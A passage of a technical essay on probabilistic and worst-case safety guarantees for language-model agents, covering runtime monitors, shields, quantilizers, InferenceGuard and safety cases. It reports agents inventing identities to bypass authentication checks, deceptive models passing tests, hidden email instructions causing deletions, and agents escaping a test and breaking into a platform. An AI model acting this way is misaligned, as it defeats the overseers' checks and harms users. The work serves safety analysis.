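3. During a run, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that the chain never enters an unsafe state from the present one. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard warns the agent or stops it.

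Wang and colleagues tested the predictions in seven simulated driving scenarios, using a driving system that combined neural networks with hand-written rules rather than a language model. ProbGuard warned before every violation. At its loosest threshold, the average warning time ranged from a hundredth of a second to almost 16 seconds, depending on the scenario, so some warnings came too late to act on. In household tasks with a language-model agent, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agent still completed 80 percent as many tasks as before.

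The method comes with an error guarantee. Let $\hat P$ be the probability of staying safe in the learned chain and $P$ the probability in the true one. With enough data,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat P - P| \leq \varepsilon\big) \geq 1-\delta,$$

where the outer probability is over the runs that happened to be in the logs. The condition on the amount of data is severe. Small errors in transition probabilities can add up over a long run, and the required number of visits to each state grows with the square of a factor that measures this amplification. For driving, Wang and colleagues put the factor at $10^7$ to $10^8$, so its square is at least $10^{14}$. They switched to a weaker guarantee with a lower data requirement, and then collected only 30 runs per scenario, which they acknowledge is far too few for certification. The warning times are therefore experimental results, and the guarantee doesn't stand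 behind them.

The guarantee is also poorly suited to very rare failures. The error $\varepsilon$ is absolute, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ a predicted risk of 0.001 could really be 0.011. Measuring a one-in-a-million transition to within one in a million, with 95 percent confidence, requires about 15 million visits to the state under the formula that Wang and colleagues take from earlier work, even with no amplification. Direct testing would need only three million clean runs. A learned chain saves data only if each step on the path to failure is fairly common, as in multilevel splitting.

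By default, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to every possible transition, so that transitions missing from the logs still get a nonzero probability. If a state has three possible successors and the logs contain 100 visits to it, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/103, or about 1 percent. That is probably too high, but it errs on the side of caution. For driving, Wang and colleagues use the raw frequencies, which give the same transition a probability of zero. The monitor then treats a crash from a given state as impossible if the logs contain no crash from that state. An importance sampler that finds no bad inputs fails in the same way.

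No amount of data makes up for a badly chosen set of states. If no question asks whether the agent has deleted a file, the chain contains no estimate of that risk. Distinctions that the expert leaves out also disappear. Suppose an office agent deletes something it shouldn't after one ordinary email in 1,000, but after half of the emails in which an attacker has hidden an instruction, and that 1 percent of emails are of the second sort. If the only state is "has read an email", the learned risk is

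$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.5 \approx 0.006.$$

The learned chain's estimate of 0.6 percent is the correct average, and it satisfies the guarantee. But a monitor that uses this estimate and intervenes when the risk exceeds 1 percent will never intervene, even after an email that leads to a deletion half the time. If attackers send ten times as many such emails, the average rises to about 5 percent, but the chain learned from the old logs still gives 0.6 percent.

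## Building a guarantee around an agent that samples

A designer can make a safety property hold on every run of an agent without knowing the agent's sampling probabilities. Designers usually do this with a shield, a component between the agent and its tools that blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to reinforcement learners in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

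### Computing a shield

The designer builds a shield in four steps:

1. Write down a model of everything the agent can affect. The model lists the states, the actions available in each, and every outcome each action can have. It needs no probabilities. If the rule depends on the past, the model also includes the states of an automaton, as in model checking.
2. Mark the states in which the agent has already broken the rule.
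3. Mark any other state in which every available action has at least one outcome in a marked state. Repeat until there is nothing new to mark.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions whose outcomes are all unmarked.

Step 3 finds what Berthon and colleagues call an attractor, which here is the set of states from which an opponent who picks the outcomes can force a violation. An unmarked state has at least one allowed action, since otherwise step 3 would have marked it. So if the agent starts in an unmarked state and takes only allowed actions, it stays in unmarked states and never breaks the rule.

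Suppose an office agent works on one file and must never let the latest version disappear without a backup. It can wait, edit the file, back it up, delete it or schedule a clean-up. Each backup attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and a failed attempt changes nothing. Nobody can cancel a scheduled clean-up, which deletes the file right after the agent's next action.

Step 2 marks the state "deleted without a backup". Step 3 then marks "not backed up, clean-up scheduled", because a backup attempt may fail even if the agent makes it at once. A second pass marks no more states.

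| State | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Not backed up | wait, edit, back up | delete, schedule a clean-up |
| Backed up | everything | nothing |
| Backed up, clean-up scheduled | everything except editing | edit |

A simpler guard that checked only delete commands would let the agent schedule a clean-up for a file with no backup. The agent would then have only one chance to back it up, and would lose the file at least one time in 100.

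The table applies whatever the agent samples, even if its language model gives "delete" a probability of 0.99. But the shield needs a way to replace a blocked action. If it resamples from the model until it gets an allowed action, it may never terminate. Never terminating has probability zero with the full softmax distribution, but is certain if top-p sampling has dropped every allowed action. A fixed replacement, such as "wait", avoids the problem.

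The guarantee depends on the model and the rule being right. Including an outcome that never happens only makes the shield stricter, but leaving out one that can happen is dangerous. For example, if the agent can "edit" a file by emptying it, the loss of the whole text counts as an ordinary edit in the model. If the agent can run shell commands that bypass the shield, the proof doesn't cover them. The rule can also be wrong, for example if it counts a backup that nobody can restore.

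Bensalem, Dong and colleagues object in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) that shielding requires knowledge of the environment that designers of language-model agents cannot have. The objection is fair for an agent with an unrestricted shell or web browser, but much weaker for one that can reach files only through a tool with five operations, since an engineer can list what each operation does. Designers can often get the knowledge that shielding requires by giving the agent fewer and simpler tools.

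Some shields allow an action if the probability of a violation stays below a limit. With a limit of 1 percent, the agent could schedule the clean-up first and make the backup afterwards. But it could do so for every file, and over 100 files it would have a 63 percent chance of losing at least one. The designer would also need to know how often backups fail, which the stricter shield does not require.

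### Combining a sure requirement with an almost-sure one

A shield does not make the agent finish its work, since waiting forever breaks no safety rule. If the agent should also delete the file eventually, it can keep trying to make a backup until it succeeds, and then delete the file. It then obeys the backup rule surely and reaches its goal almost surely.

This method works whenever the sure requirement is a safety property. The designer first computes the shield, then looks for a strategy that reaches the goal almost surely using only the actions it allows. This order doesn't exclude any valid strategy, because a strategy that ever took a blocked action could not be surely safe.

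Combining the two criteria is harder when the sure requirement includes liveness. The general problem, in which the second requirement must hold either almost surely or with a stated probability, is called "beyond worst-case" synthesis. The strategy described earlier, with ever longer rounds and an occasional fallback, solves one case. Berthon and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable strategy exists is in NP ∩ coNP, the same complexity class as the classical problem of meeting one such requirement surely. Every answer, yes or no, therefore has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

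Sometimes no strategy exists, although one can come as close as one likes. Gaba gives an example with three states, which the following story adapts with simpler numbers. An agent processes one record a minute with its old tool. It can try to install a new tool that processes five a minute. Each attempt takes two minutes, during which the agent processes nothing, and succeeds half the time. There are two requirements:

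- Surely, from some point on, whenever one starts counting, the average reaches at least one record a minute within two minutes.
- Almost surely, the same holds with five records a minute.

These are window mean-payoff requirements. They are stricter than a requirement on the long-run average, which can hide long periods of poor performance.

To meet the first requirement surely, the agent must make only finitely many failed attempts on every run, because each one creates a two-minute window with no records. Even if every attempt fails, it must eventually stop trying. To meet the second requirement almost surely, it must keep trying until it succeeds. These requirements conflict in the same way as those for the coin program, which had to stop on every run but was also meant to see heads.

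The two requirements no longer conflict if the second need only be limit-sure. An agent that gives up after 20 failures meets the first requirement on every run and misses the second with probability less than one in a million.

Making the attempts rarer does not help, since there would still be infinitely many failures. It would help if the first requirement were only that the long-run average reach one record a minute. The agent could then work for longer and longer between attempts and never have to give up, because its average would approach one even on the unluckiest run. A designer who finds that two requirements conflict should therefore check whether the sure one needs to cover every window. Gaba's algorithms decide whether a given pair of window requirements is achievable, in either the almost-sure or the limit-sure sense. They take time polynomial in the size of the model and the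 length of the window.

### InferenceGuard and "almost surely safe" text

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) claims an almost-sure guarantee for the text that a language model writes. Its method, InferenceGuard, searches among possible continuations for ones that are both useful and safe, without retraining the model.

Each token has a safety cost $c_t$, and each answer has a budget $d$. Many methods require only that the expected total cost be at most $d$. If half the answers cost 0 and half cost 20, they meet a budget of 10 on average, but half of them overspend. Ji and colleagues instead require the total to stay within the budget with probability one. They add a number $z_t$ to the state of the system, which keeps track of what is left:

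$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is 0.999 in the experiments, gives later costs slightly less weight. Without discounting, $z_t$ is the unspent budget. The method then uses a new cost that equals the ordinary task cost while $z_t$ is positive and is infinite once $z_t$ reaches zero.

The theorem states that a policy minimising the expected new cost is safe with probability one if the minimum is finite. This is because overspending has infinite new cost, so a policy that overspent with any positive probability would have infinite expected cost.

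The guarantee depends heavily on the minimum being finite, which is true only if some policy is already safe with probability one. Such a policy plausibly exists if the model can always give a short refusal at zero cost, but the theorem does not prove that it does. The theory also assumes that the model's internal vectors contain all the information needed to predict costs and next states, and that costs are never negative. Some average costs in the experiments are negative, including InferenceGuard's, so the second assumption fails unless the software adjusts the costs before adding them up.

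Because answers have a maximum length, overspending is a safety violation that is visible after finitely many tokens. If the theorem applies, the policy therefore stays within the budget on every run it can produce, not just almost every run, so in effect it acts as a shield for text.

Ji and colleagues explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", but the theorem, which uses an infinite cost, gives a probability of exactly one. Software cannot use an infinite cost, so they replace it with a large number $n$. Suppose a safe policy has an expected cost of 10, while a risky one costs 9 but overspends with probability $p$. The risky policy has a lower expected cost overall if $p$ is below about $1/n$. With $n = 1{,}000$, even a perfect optimiser could choose a policy that fails almost once in 1,000 answers. Raising $n$ makes the probability of failure as small as one likes,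 which is a limit-sure guarantee.

The practical algorithm is not a perfect optimiser either. In the experiments it does the following:

1. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. It scores them with a model that estimates safety costs. One version also uses a critic, a smaller network that predicts whether the finished answer will stay within the budget, and counts a prediction above 0.5 as safe.
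3. If no continuation looks safe, it samples again and avoids the tokens that it has just tried. After the second round it goes on with what it has, safe or not.
4. It keeps the best quarter and repeats until the answer is complete.

If each continuation had a 1 percent chance of being safe, independently of the others, all 256 samples from two rounds would be unsafe about 8 percent of the time. In those cases, the algorithm would continue with an unsafe text.

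| Share of answers within the budget | Model alone | InferenceGuard | InferenceGuard with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, not trained for safety | 29.47% | 88.14% | 91.04% |
| Beaver-7B-v3, trained for safety | 75.89% | 99.7% | 100% |

These are large improvements, but with the critic Alpaca-7B takes 71 seconds to produce an answer instead of about one. About one Alpaca answer in 11 still exceeds the budget, so the experiment shows threshold satisfaction at roughly 0.91 for that model. For Beaver, if the test used all 3,400 prompts in the test set, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about one failure in 1,100.

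The cost model that guides the search also scores the results, so an unsafe answer that it wrongly rates as safe during the search will also pass the test. A high score also does not guarantee a usable answer. A rival method that follows the cost model token by token kept 98.4 percent of Beaver's answers within the budget, but its sample answers are barely grammatical, while InferenceGuard's read much better. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attacks on the model to future work, so the results provide little evidence about users who try to get round its safeguards.

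### Sampling from the best part of a trusted distribution

InferenceGuard and shields both need somebody to define failure in advance. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed in *Quantilizers*, limits the risk of failures that nobody has described. Taylor's concern is that an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action may cause a disaster if the score leaves something out. An agent told to free disk space, for example, could score highest by deleting everything.

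A quantilizer starts with a distribution $P$ that its designer trusts, such as how often human administrators take each action in the same situation. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the probability, and samples from them in their original proportions. With $q = 0.01$, it picks at random from the best 1 percent of what an administrator might do.

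Let $Q$ be the quantilizer's distribution. An action that it keeps has probability $P(a)/q$, and an action that it discards has probability zero. If the cut-off falls on an action, the quantilizer keeps only part of that action's probability. So $Q(a) \leq P(a)/q$ for every action. Let $F$ be the set of actions that cause a failure, with total probability $p$ under $P$. Then

$$Q(F) = \sum_{a \in F} Q(a) \;\leq\; \frac1q \sum_{a \in F} P(a) = \frac{p}{q}.$$

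For $p = 10^{-6}$ and $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer fails with probability at most $10^{-4}$. It reaches this bound if all the failures are among the top 1 percent of scores, as they would be if deleting everything frees the most space. Over a million decisions, the administrators would average one failure and the quantilizer up to 100. A smaller $q$ gives higher scores but a weaker bound, which becomes useless when $q \le p$.

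Taking the best of 100 samples from $P$ is about as risky. The probability that at least one sample is a failure is at most $100p$, so the agent picks a failure with probability at most $10^{-4}$. Methods that choose the best of many answers from a language model therefore have a similar bound, provided the model rarely fails.

The bound depends on the accuracy of $p$, and confirming a rate of one in a million would take three million decisions without a failure. If the designer uses a language model that imitates administrators, $p$ is the model's failure rate, not the administrators'. The rate may also vary with the situation. Suppose that a disk is full 1 percent of the time, and that administrators make all their disastrous deletions then. When the disk is full, their failure rate is $10^{-4}$ and the quantilizer's bound is $10^{-2}$.

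The harm must also depend only on the action itself. Restarting a server is harmless if administrators do it once a month, but an agent that makes a decision every minute might restart it all day. For a task that takes $k$ actions, the bound is still $p/q$ if the agent quantilizes complete plans, but if it quantilizes each action separately, a sequence can become up to $(1/q)^k$ times as likely as under $P$. With $q = 0.01$, three actions raise the bound on a one-in-a-million failure to 1.

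### From written requirements to enforced rules

A shield enforces a formal rule, but people state their requirements in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents, and concludes that translating such requirements into formal rules is the main bottleneck.

Their clearest evidence comes from Planetarium, a benchmark on which models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote valid code 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent of its translations had the right meaning. The best model with special training reached 34.2 percent. Both results come from older models translating planning problems rather than safety rules, so they are a poor estimate of how often a current model would mistranslate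 a rule about backups. The more lasting lesson is that valid code can have the wrong meaning. For example, a model might translate "back up before deleting" as "if there is a deletion, there is eventually a backup". A shield could enforce that formula, but it allows the agent to delete first.

Blocking an agent's unsafe actions also may not make it complete its tasks correctly. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' transactions under written policies. The system blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents invented user identities to get past authentication checks, and found other unsafe routes when the direct one was blocked. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax".

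A catch rate of 94 percent per action gives a weaker guarantee over a whole task. If an agent tries ten unsafe actions and the system catches each independently with probability 0.94, it catches all ten only 54 percent of the time. An agent that looks for another route after every refusal makes more such attempts. A shield computed from a complete model would block every unsafe route, but the agent might then fail to find a way to finish the task.

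The results were much better for Agent-C, a system that makes the model generate a permitted tool call in place of a forbidden one. Dantas and colleagues report that it raised GPT-5's compliance with rules about the order of actions from 83.7 to 100 percent, and the share of tasks completed from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. So a shield does not have to reduce task completion. The action it substitutes may matter as much as which actions it blocks, and "wait" is safe but often unhelpful.

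This evidence is thin, and for the verifier tax it comes from a single study. Dantas and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence for their nine main claims on GRADE, a standard scale. Seven got the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that further studies are likely to give substantially different figures. The other two were rated "Moderate".

The survey also has weaknesses. Only one person did the original screening. When the team repeated the search in September 2026, the new search found only 13 of the 38 studies, along with ten eligible ones that the original had missed. Three reviewers largely agreed on which of the new results to include, but all three rejected three studies that are in the survey. The survey's figures are therefore more useful as warnings about what can go wrong than as estimates of how often it does.

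### Layered probabilistic contracts

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. They propose three layers, illustrated by a robot that visits the residents of a care home:

- The user layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's policies, before the robot observes anything. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
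- The operational layer checks whether the present situation is one in which the robot has approval to act. It would block a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer monitors the robot's movements. It would stop the robot if somebody stepped into its path.

Each layer has a contract. If its assumptions hold, it delivers its guarantee with at least a stated probability, and the guarantee of one layer is the assumption of the next. If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, then

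$$P(\text{all three hold}) \geq p_U + p_O + p_F - 2.$$

If each of the three layers works with probability 0.99, the whole system is safe with probability at least 0.97. This bound comes from adding the three failure probabilities, as in the earlier risk budgets, and doesn't require the failures to be independent. The layers check different things, so one layer can't make up for another's failure. If one works only 95 percent of the time, the whole system is safe at most 95 percent of the time.

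Bensalem and colleagues also give a second lower bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. As printed, this bound is wrong when all three layers can fail at once. Suppose they always fail together, with probability 0.01. The system is then safe with probability 0.99, but the formula gives $0.97 + 0.03 = 1$. The correct formula also subtracts the probability that all three fail together. The mistake matters most when the same language model runs several layers, because one misleading message may make them all fail.

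The proposal is a position paper without experiments, and it acknowledges several gaps. Nobody yet has a good method for estimating the probabilities, because each step of an agent's run depends on the previous ones and the agent's circumstances change. Developers also have to redo the estimates whenever they replace the model. The contracts don't require the agent to complete its task, so a layer that blocked every action would satisfy its contract, and the verifier tax could be as high as before.

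The argument about timing is sound, but it doesn't show that every agent needs three separate layers. An office agent has no physical movement to control, and the file shield already uses information as it arrives, since it checks for a backup at the moment of deletion. Bensalem and colleagues would reply that such a component contains the stages implicitly. Separate contracts would still make it easier to identify which check had failed.

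A contract's probability can also be misleading when it describes a designer's doubt about a rule. Suppose an engineer is 99 percent sure that a model has translated the backup rule correctly. If the translation is wrong, the shield will permit the forbidden deletion every time the agent attempts it, not in one run out of 100, so the engineer cannot treat those failures as rare when setting a risk budget for a million runs. The engineer would do better to test the formula on short runs whose correct verdicts are obvious. "Back up, delete" should pass and "delete, back up" should fail. "Back up, edit, delete" should also fail because the backup no longer contains the latest version, but a formula that checks only whether a backup has ever happened would let it through.

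## Judging when a rare or probability-zero failure may be ignored

An operator can ignore a failure whose probability is exactly zero if the assumptions behind the zero hold in the real system. A failure with a small positive probability needs a separate argument, because it will probably happen if the program runs often enough.

The main reason to ignore a failure of probability zero, called a null event, is that it adds nothing to the expected loss. If an endless retry loop would cost a company ten million dollars but has probability zero, its expected cost is zero. More runs don't change this, because countably many null events still have total probability zero. Sometimes such failures are also unavoidable, since no program solves the dining philosophers' problem, or consensus with a possible crash, on every run.

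A designer who ignores the endless run may still need a threshold for long waits, since a proof of termination sets no time limit.

### Objections to ignoring null events

Every endless sequence of coin tosses has probability zero, so some probability-zero event must occur when a coin is tossed forever. But a designer is worried about a set of bad runs defined in advance by the specification, and the chance that the actual run falls into that set is zero.

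Some philosophers assign an endless run of heads an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Timothy Williamson argues against this in *How Probable Is an Infinite Sequence of Heads?* (2007). Let $p$ be the probability that every toss lands heads. The tosses from the second onwards form a sequence of the same kind, so the probability that they all land heads is also $p$. The first toss must land heads too, so $p = p/2$, which is true only if $p$ is zero. Critics reply that the two sequences need not have the same probability, because one contains a toss that the other lacks. The dispute makes little difference to a designer, because an infinitesimal chance of a finite loss is worth less than any real sum of money and could only decide between options that are otherwise equal.

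The next objection applies when two programs have equal expected loss. Suppose one program succeeds on every run, and another does equally well except on a null set of runs, where it fails. The first weakly dominates the second because it is never worse and sometimes better, so a designer should choose it if it has no other disadvantage. For example, if the dining philosophers need not be identical, numbering the chopsticks and having each philosopher lift the lower-numbered one first rules out deadlock without coin flips. But the first program no longer dominates if it does slightly worse on ordinary runs, because it is then worse on almost all runs.

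Removing a probability-zero failure can introduce a worse one. Ben-Or's consensus protocol can run forever, but only with probability zero. If an engineer changed it to stop on every run, the new version would violate agreement or validity with positive probability under some scheduler. If it instead satisfied both with probability one, it would satisfy them on every run, because both are safety properties. Replacing every coin toss with "heads" would then give a deterministic protocol of the kind that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved impossible.

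A more practical objection is that most programs don't toss coins. They use a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates a sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. A run that is null under true randomness can then be the run that actually happens. One old and simple kind of generator uses the rule

$$x_{n+1} = (a x_n + c) \bmod 2^k.$$

The longest possible cycle requires $a$ and $c$ to be odd, which makes $x_n$ alternate between odd and even. A program that treats odd as heads and even as tails, and stops after two heads in a row, will therefore never stop. With a fair coin it would stop almost surely, after six tosses on average.

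Reusing a seed causes similar trouble. If five philosophers run the same program from the same seed, they all choose the same side every time, and under a scheduler that goes round the table, none of them ever eats. An agent can fail the same way if its software fixes the seed to make its runs reproducible. If a retry restores the original context and seed, the model writes the same text and fails again, however many retries the software allows.

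A designer can state what the proof needs from the random number generator and check that the generator provides it. For a finite-state program, checking almost-sure correctness doesn't require the exact probabilities. Varacca and Völzer's result lets the designer replace probability with a suitable fairness assumption, though a generator that only alternates between heads and tails would fail that assumption too. A cryptographic generator gives a different assurance. Suppose a program stops within a million steps with probability 0.999999 when its tosses are truly random. If it stopped noticeably less often with the generator, an attacker could use the program to distinguish the generator's output from true randomness, which cryptographers believe no feasible computation can do.

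This assurance covers only runs of feasible length. If a 128-bit seed is the program's only source of chance, there are $2^{128}$ possible runs. The program either stops for every seed or runs forever with probability at least $2^{-128}$, about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. With pseudo-randomness, a guarantee that holds almost surely therefore holds for every seed. The designer can ignore a probability of $3 \times 10^{-39}$ because it is so small, even though it is not zero.

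The proof no longer applies if an opponent can predict the tosses. Suppose a program keeps sending a message over one of two channels, chosen each time by a coin toss, and an attacker can jam one channel at a time. If the attacker has to choose before learning the toss, each attempt gets through with probability 1/2, so the message arrives almost surely. An attacker who can predict the tosses can block every attempt. Python's standard random module uses the Mersenne Twister, and an attacker who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs of that generator can calculate all the later ones. The proofs by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis and by Ben-Or assume that the scheduler can see past tosses but not future ones, so the designer has to keep the generator's state secret.

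### Expected loss and negligible probabilities

The usual way to judge a failure of positive probability is to multiply its probability by its cost and compare the result with the cost of prevention. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a database in one run out of 100 million, and each deletion costs two million dollars. The expected loss is two cents per run, so a check that prevents the deletion is worth buying at one cent per run but not at five.

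This method never treats a positive probability as zero, and some philosophers think this is a mistake. Their standard example is the St Petersburg game, which uses the coin program. A player receives two dollars if the first heads comes at the first toss, four if it comes at the second, eight at the third, and so on. The possibility that the first heads comes at toss $n$ adds $\frac{1}{2^n} \times 2^n = 1$ dollar to the expected payoff. The expected payoff is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even a hundred dollars to play.

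Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, proposes that for every decision there is some positive probability below which a rational person may ignore an outcome. He compares this with engineering tolerances, where nobody can demand infinite precision and the acceptable error depends on the job. Bradley Monton (2019) goes further in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. With a cut-off of one in a million, the St Petersburg game is worth 19 dollars, because the probability that heads first comes up on the twentieth toss is just below the cut-off.

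Neither view gives a single cut-off that is correct for everybody. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. An operator who applied Buffon's figure to single runs could ignore a failure that happens once in 20,000 runs, but a service with a million runs a day would then fail about 50 times a day.

The grouping problem arises here because the risk of each run is below the cut-off while the risk of the deployment is far above it. The advice therefore depends on whether the operator makes one decision about the service or a million decisions about runs. Applying the cut-off to the whole deployment resolves this for a single operator, but the same problem recurs across operators. If 50,000 operators each run a service with a one-in-20,000 chance of a disaster, each may ignore that risk by Buffon's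 standard. Yet if the services fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is about 92 percent. Someone has to consider the operators' combined risk, and no single operator has a reason to.

Outcomes need to be grouped, as runs do. If each token of a 100-token answer has probability 1/2, the whole answer has probability $2^{-100}$, about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Someone who ignored every outcome that improbable would ignore everything the model could write. The cut-off must therefore apply to a class of outcomes, such as "the agent deletes something it should have kept". Whether a risk counts can then depend on how an operator draws these classes. For example, the probability that the agent deletes at least one customer's file may be above the cut-off, even if the probability for each individual customer is below it.

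Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, argue that every way of handling such cases has an unattractive consequence. Their argument uses a chain of exchanges. Suppose someone is certain to live for one more happy year, and can exchange this for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. The next exchange again multiplies the chance by 0.999 and the years by ten. Each exchange looks worthwhile. After 50,000 of them, the person has a chance of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ of living for $10^{50{,}000}$ years, and will almost certainly die at once. There are three ways to respond:

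- A reckless theory accepts the final gamble, and so gives up a certain good for a minute chance of an enormous one. Maximising expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit.
- A timid theory refuses one of the exchanges, and so turns down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in risk.
- A non-transitive theory approves every exchange but denies that the last gamble is better than the first. It must then deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

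Ignoring small probabilities is a timid policy, and it looks especially bad when the outcomes are harms. Suppose an operator treats any probability below one in a million as zero. If one design loses a single file with probability 1.001 in a million, and another loses all of a company's data with probability 0.999 in a million, the operator will choose the second design.

Most operators can avoid this dilemma because their losses are limited. If a company is worth ten billion dollars, a $10^{-20}$ chance of losing everything has an expected cost of a hundred-millionth of a cent. Its managers can decide from the expected loss alone not to spend money on that risk, so they don't need a separate rule for ignoring it. The dilemma is harder to avoid for people who think an AI system could kill everyone, because they may see no comparable limit on the loss.

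### The worst-case debate in AI alignment

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argues that good average performance is not enough for powerful AI systems, because a single failure could quickly do irreversible damage. Developers would have to ensure that their systems never fail too badly, even in unfamiliar situations or with small probability. He is mainly concerned with what he calls malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do harm. Mere mistakes are less dangerous because they don't systematically work against people.

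Testing alone is unlikely to meet this standard. Christiano imagines that finding the $N$th kind of failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year of searching would then find 24 kinds, and a second year would add only one more, while the real world could still produce many others. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that methods that search for bad inputs face the same difficulty, because there are too many inputs to search thoroughly. This is partly why the centre is interested in estimating the probability of rare failures without finding an example, as in Wu and Hilton's work on extrapolation. Christiano also considers formal verification and tools for inspecting a model's reasoning, and expects a solution to need a combination of methods.

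People who ask for worst-case guarantees may have very different reasons. The Alignment Forum post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates six of them, and for most of them it suggests what to answer when somebody calls the bad scenario far-fetched:

- Someone is optimising against you. A misaligned AI that wants to get past ten human reviewers will look for the action they overlook. The scenario may be a strange one among all possible actions, but the opponent is selecting for strange actions.
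- Most of the possibilities are bad. Nobody needs to be hostile if most of the models that training could produce are misaligned. In that case the bad scenario isn't far-fetched at all, and the argument should be about how common bad models are.
- You want a general solution. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works under this assumption also works when nobody is listening. They can agree that the scenario is unlikely and still want to solve it.
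- You want to work where you can help most. If extra research does the most good in a world that is worse than you expect, you can prepare for that world without believing in it.
- Many unlikely things could go wrong. A terrorist among the people who label training data is improbable, but there may be a hundred equally plausible threats, and it may be worth someone's time to deal with each of them.
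- People are generally too optimistic about their plans.

The post mainly warns against confusing the first two reasons, a mistake its author admits making. Suppose a system has 100 loopholes and an engineer closes 99 of them. If loopholes are hit at random, the engineer has cut the risk to a hundredth of what it was. But this achieves almost nothing against an opponent who can find every loophole and choose which to use. The post treats a misaligned AI as an opponent but the training process as chance, because training isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model. So if training could produce a dangerous model but almost never does, that rarity is a real protection.

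This distinction is the same as the one between a scheduler and a coin. A designer who treats coin tosses as an opponent's moves will needlessly reject Ben-Or's protocol. The opposite mistake is to treat an attacker's moves as coin tosses, which will lead the designer to accept a system that the attacker can break every time.

Repeated testing makes the division less clear, because it selects among models. Suppose that one trained model in 1,000 is deceptive and passes every safety test, while each of the others passes with probability 1/10. A developer who keeps training new models until one passes will end up with a deceptive one about 1 percent of the time, ten times as often as training produces them. Nothing in the training process was hostile, but the developer selected for passing the tests, and deceptive models pass most often. Such a model would also be deceptive in every run, so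 its users could not count on the failures being rare.

The fourth reason is that alignment research reduces the chance of disaster $P$ most when $P is near 50 percent, assuming $P$ is a logistic function of how much research people have done. Under that assumption, a little more research reduces $P$ in proportion to $P(1-P)$. This is 0.25 when $P$ is 50 percent and about 0.01 when $P$ is 1 or 99 percent, so the same work achieves about 25 times as much at 50 percent. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore prepare for worlds that are worse than expected, and someone who thinks it is very likely should prepare for worlds that are better. The calculation leaves out how many other people are already working on each kind of world, and including this could reverse the advice.

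A common objection to worst-case standards is that nobody can meet them. Some machine-learning researchers expect that no available technique can make a language model robust to every input while keeping it useful. Formal verification needs a precise specification, and nobody knows how to write one for "never do serious harm".

Worst-case standards can also be too crude to guide design. Any two agents that sample from the full softmax distribution and can write the same commands have the same worst case, so a worst-case comparison gives no reason to prefer an agent that deletes a database once in a trillion runs over one that does so every week. Proponents can answer that worst-case analysis is often easier because it needs no probabilities. The file shield, for example, works without anyone knowing how often backups fail.

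A designer can combine worst-case and probabilistic analysis by assuming the worst about the parts of a system that an opponent controls, such as the text of incoming emails, and using measured probabilities for the rest. A Markov decision process with a hostile scheduler already has this form. The division is hard to make when nobody knows whether to treat the AI model itself as an opponent.

Developers who want to justify releasing a system have generally settled for showing that its risk is below some threshold. They usually do this with a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires the argument to show that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the phrase "acceptably safe". In its sketches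 of safety cases, Anthropic says that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible and that it would ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. None of these standards specifies an acceptable probability, so developers still have to choose one.

### What developers accepted and refused in 2026

OpenAI faced such a decision in 2026. In July, its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February,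 Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them.

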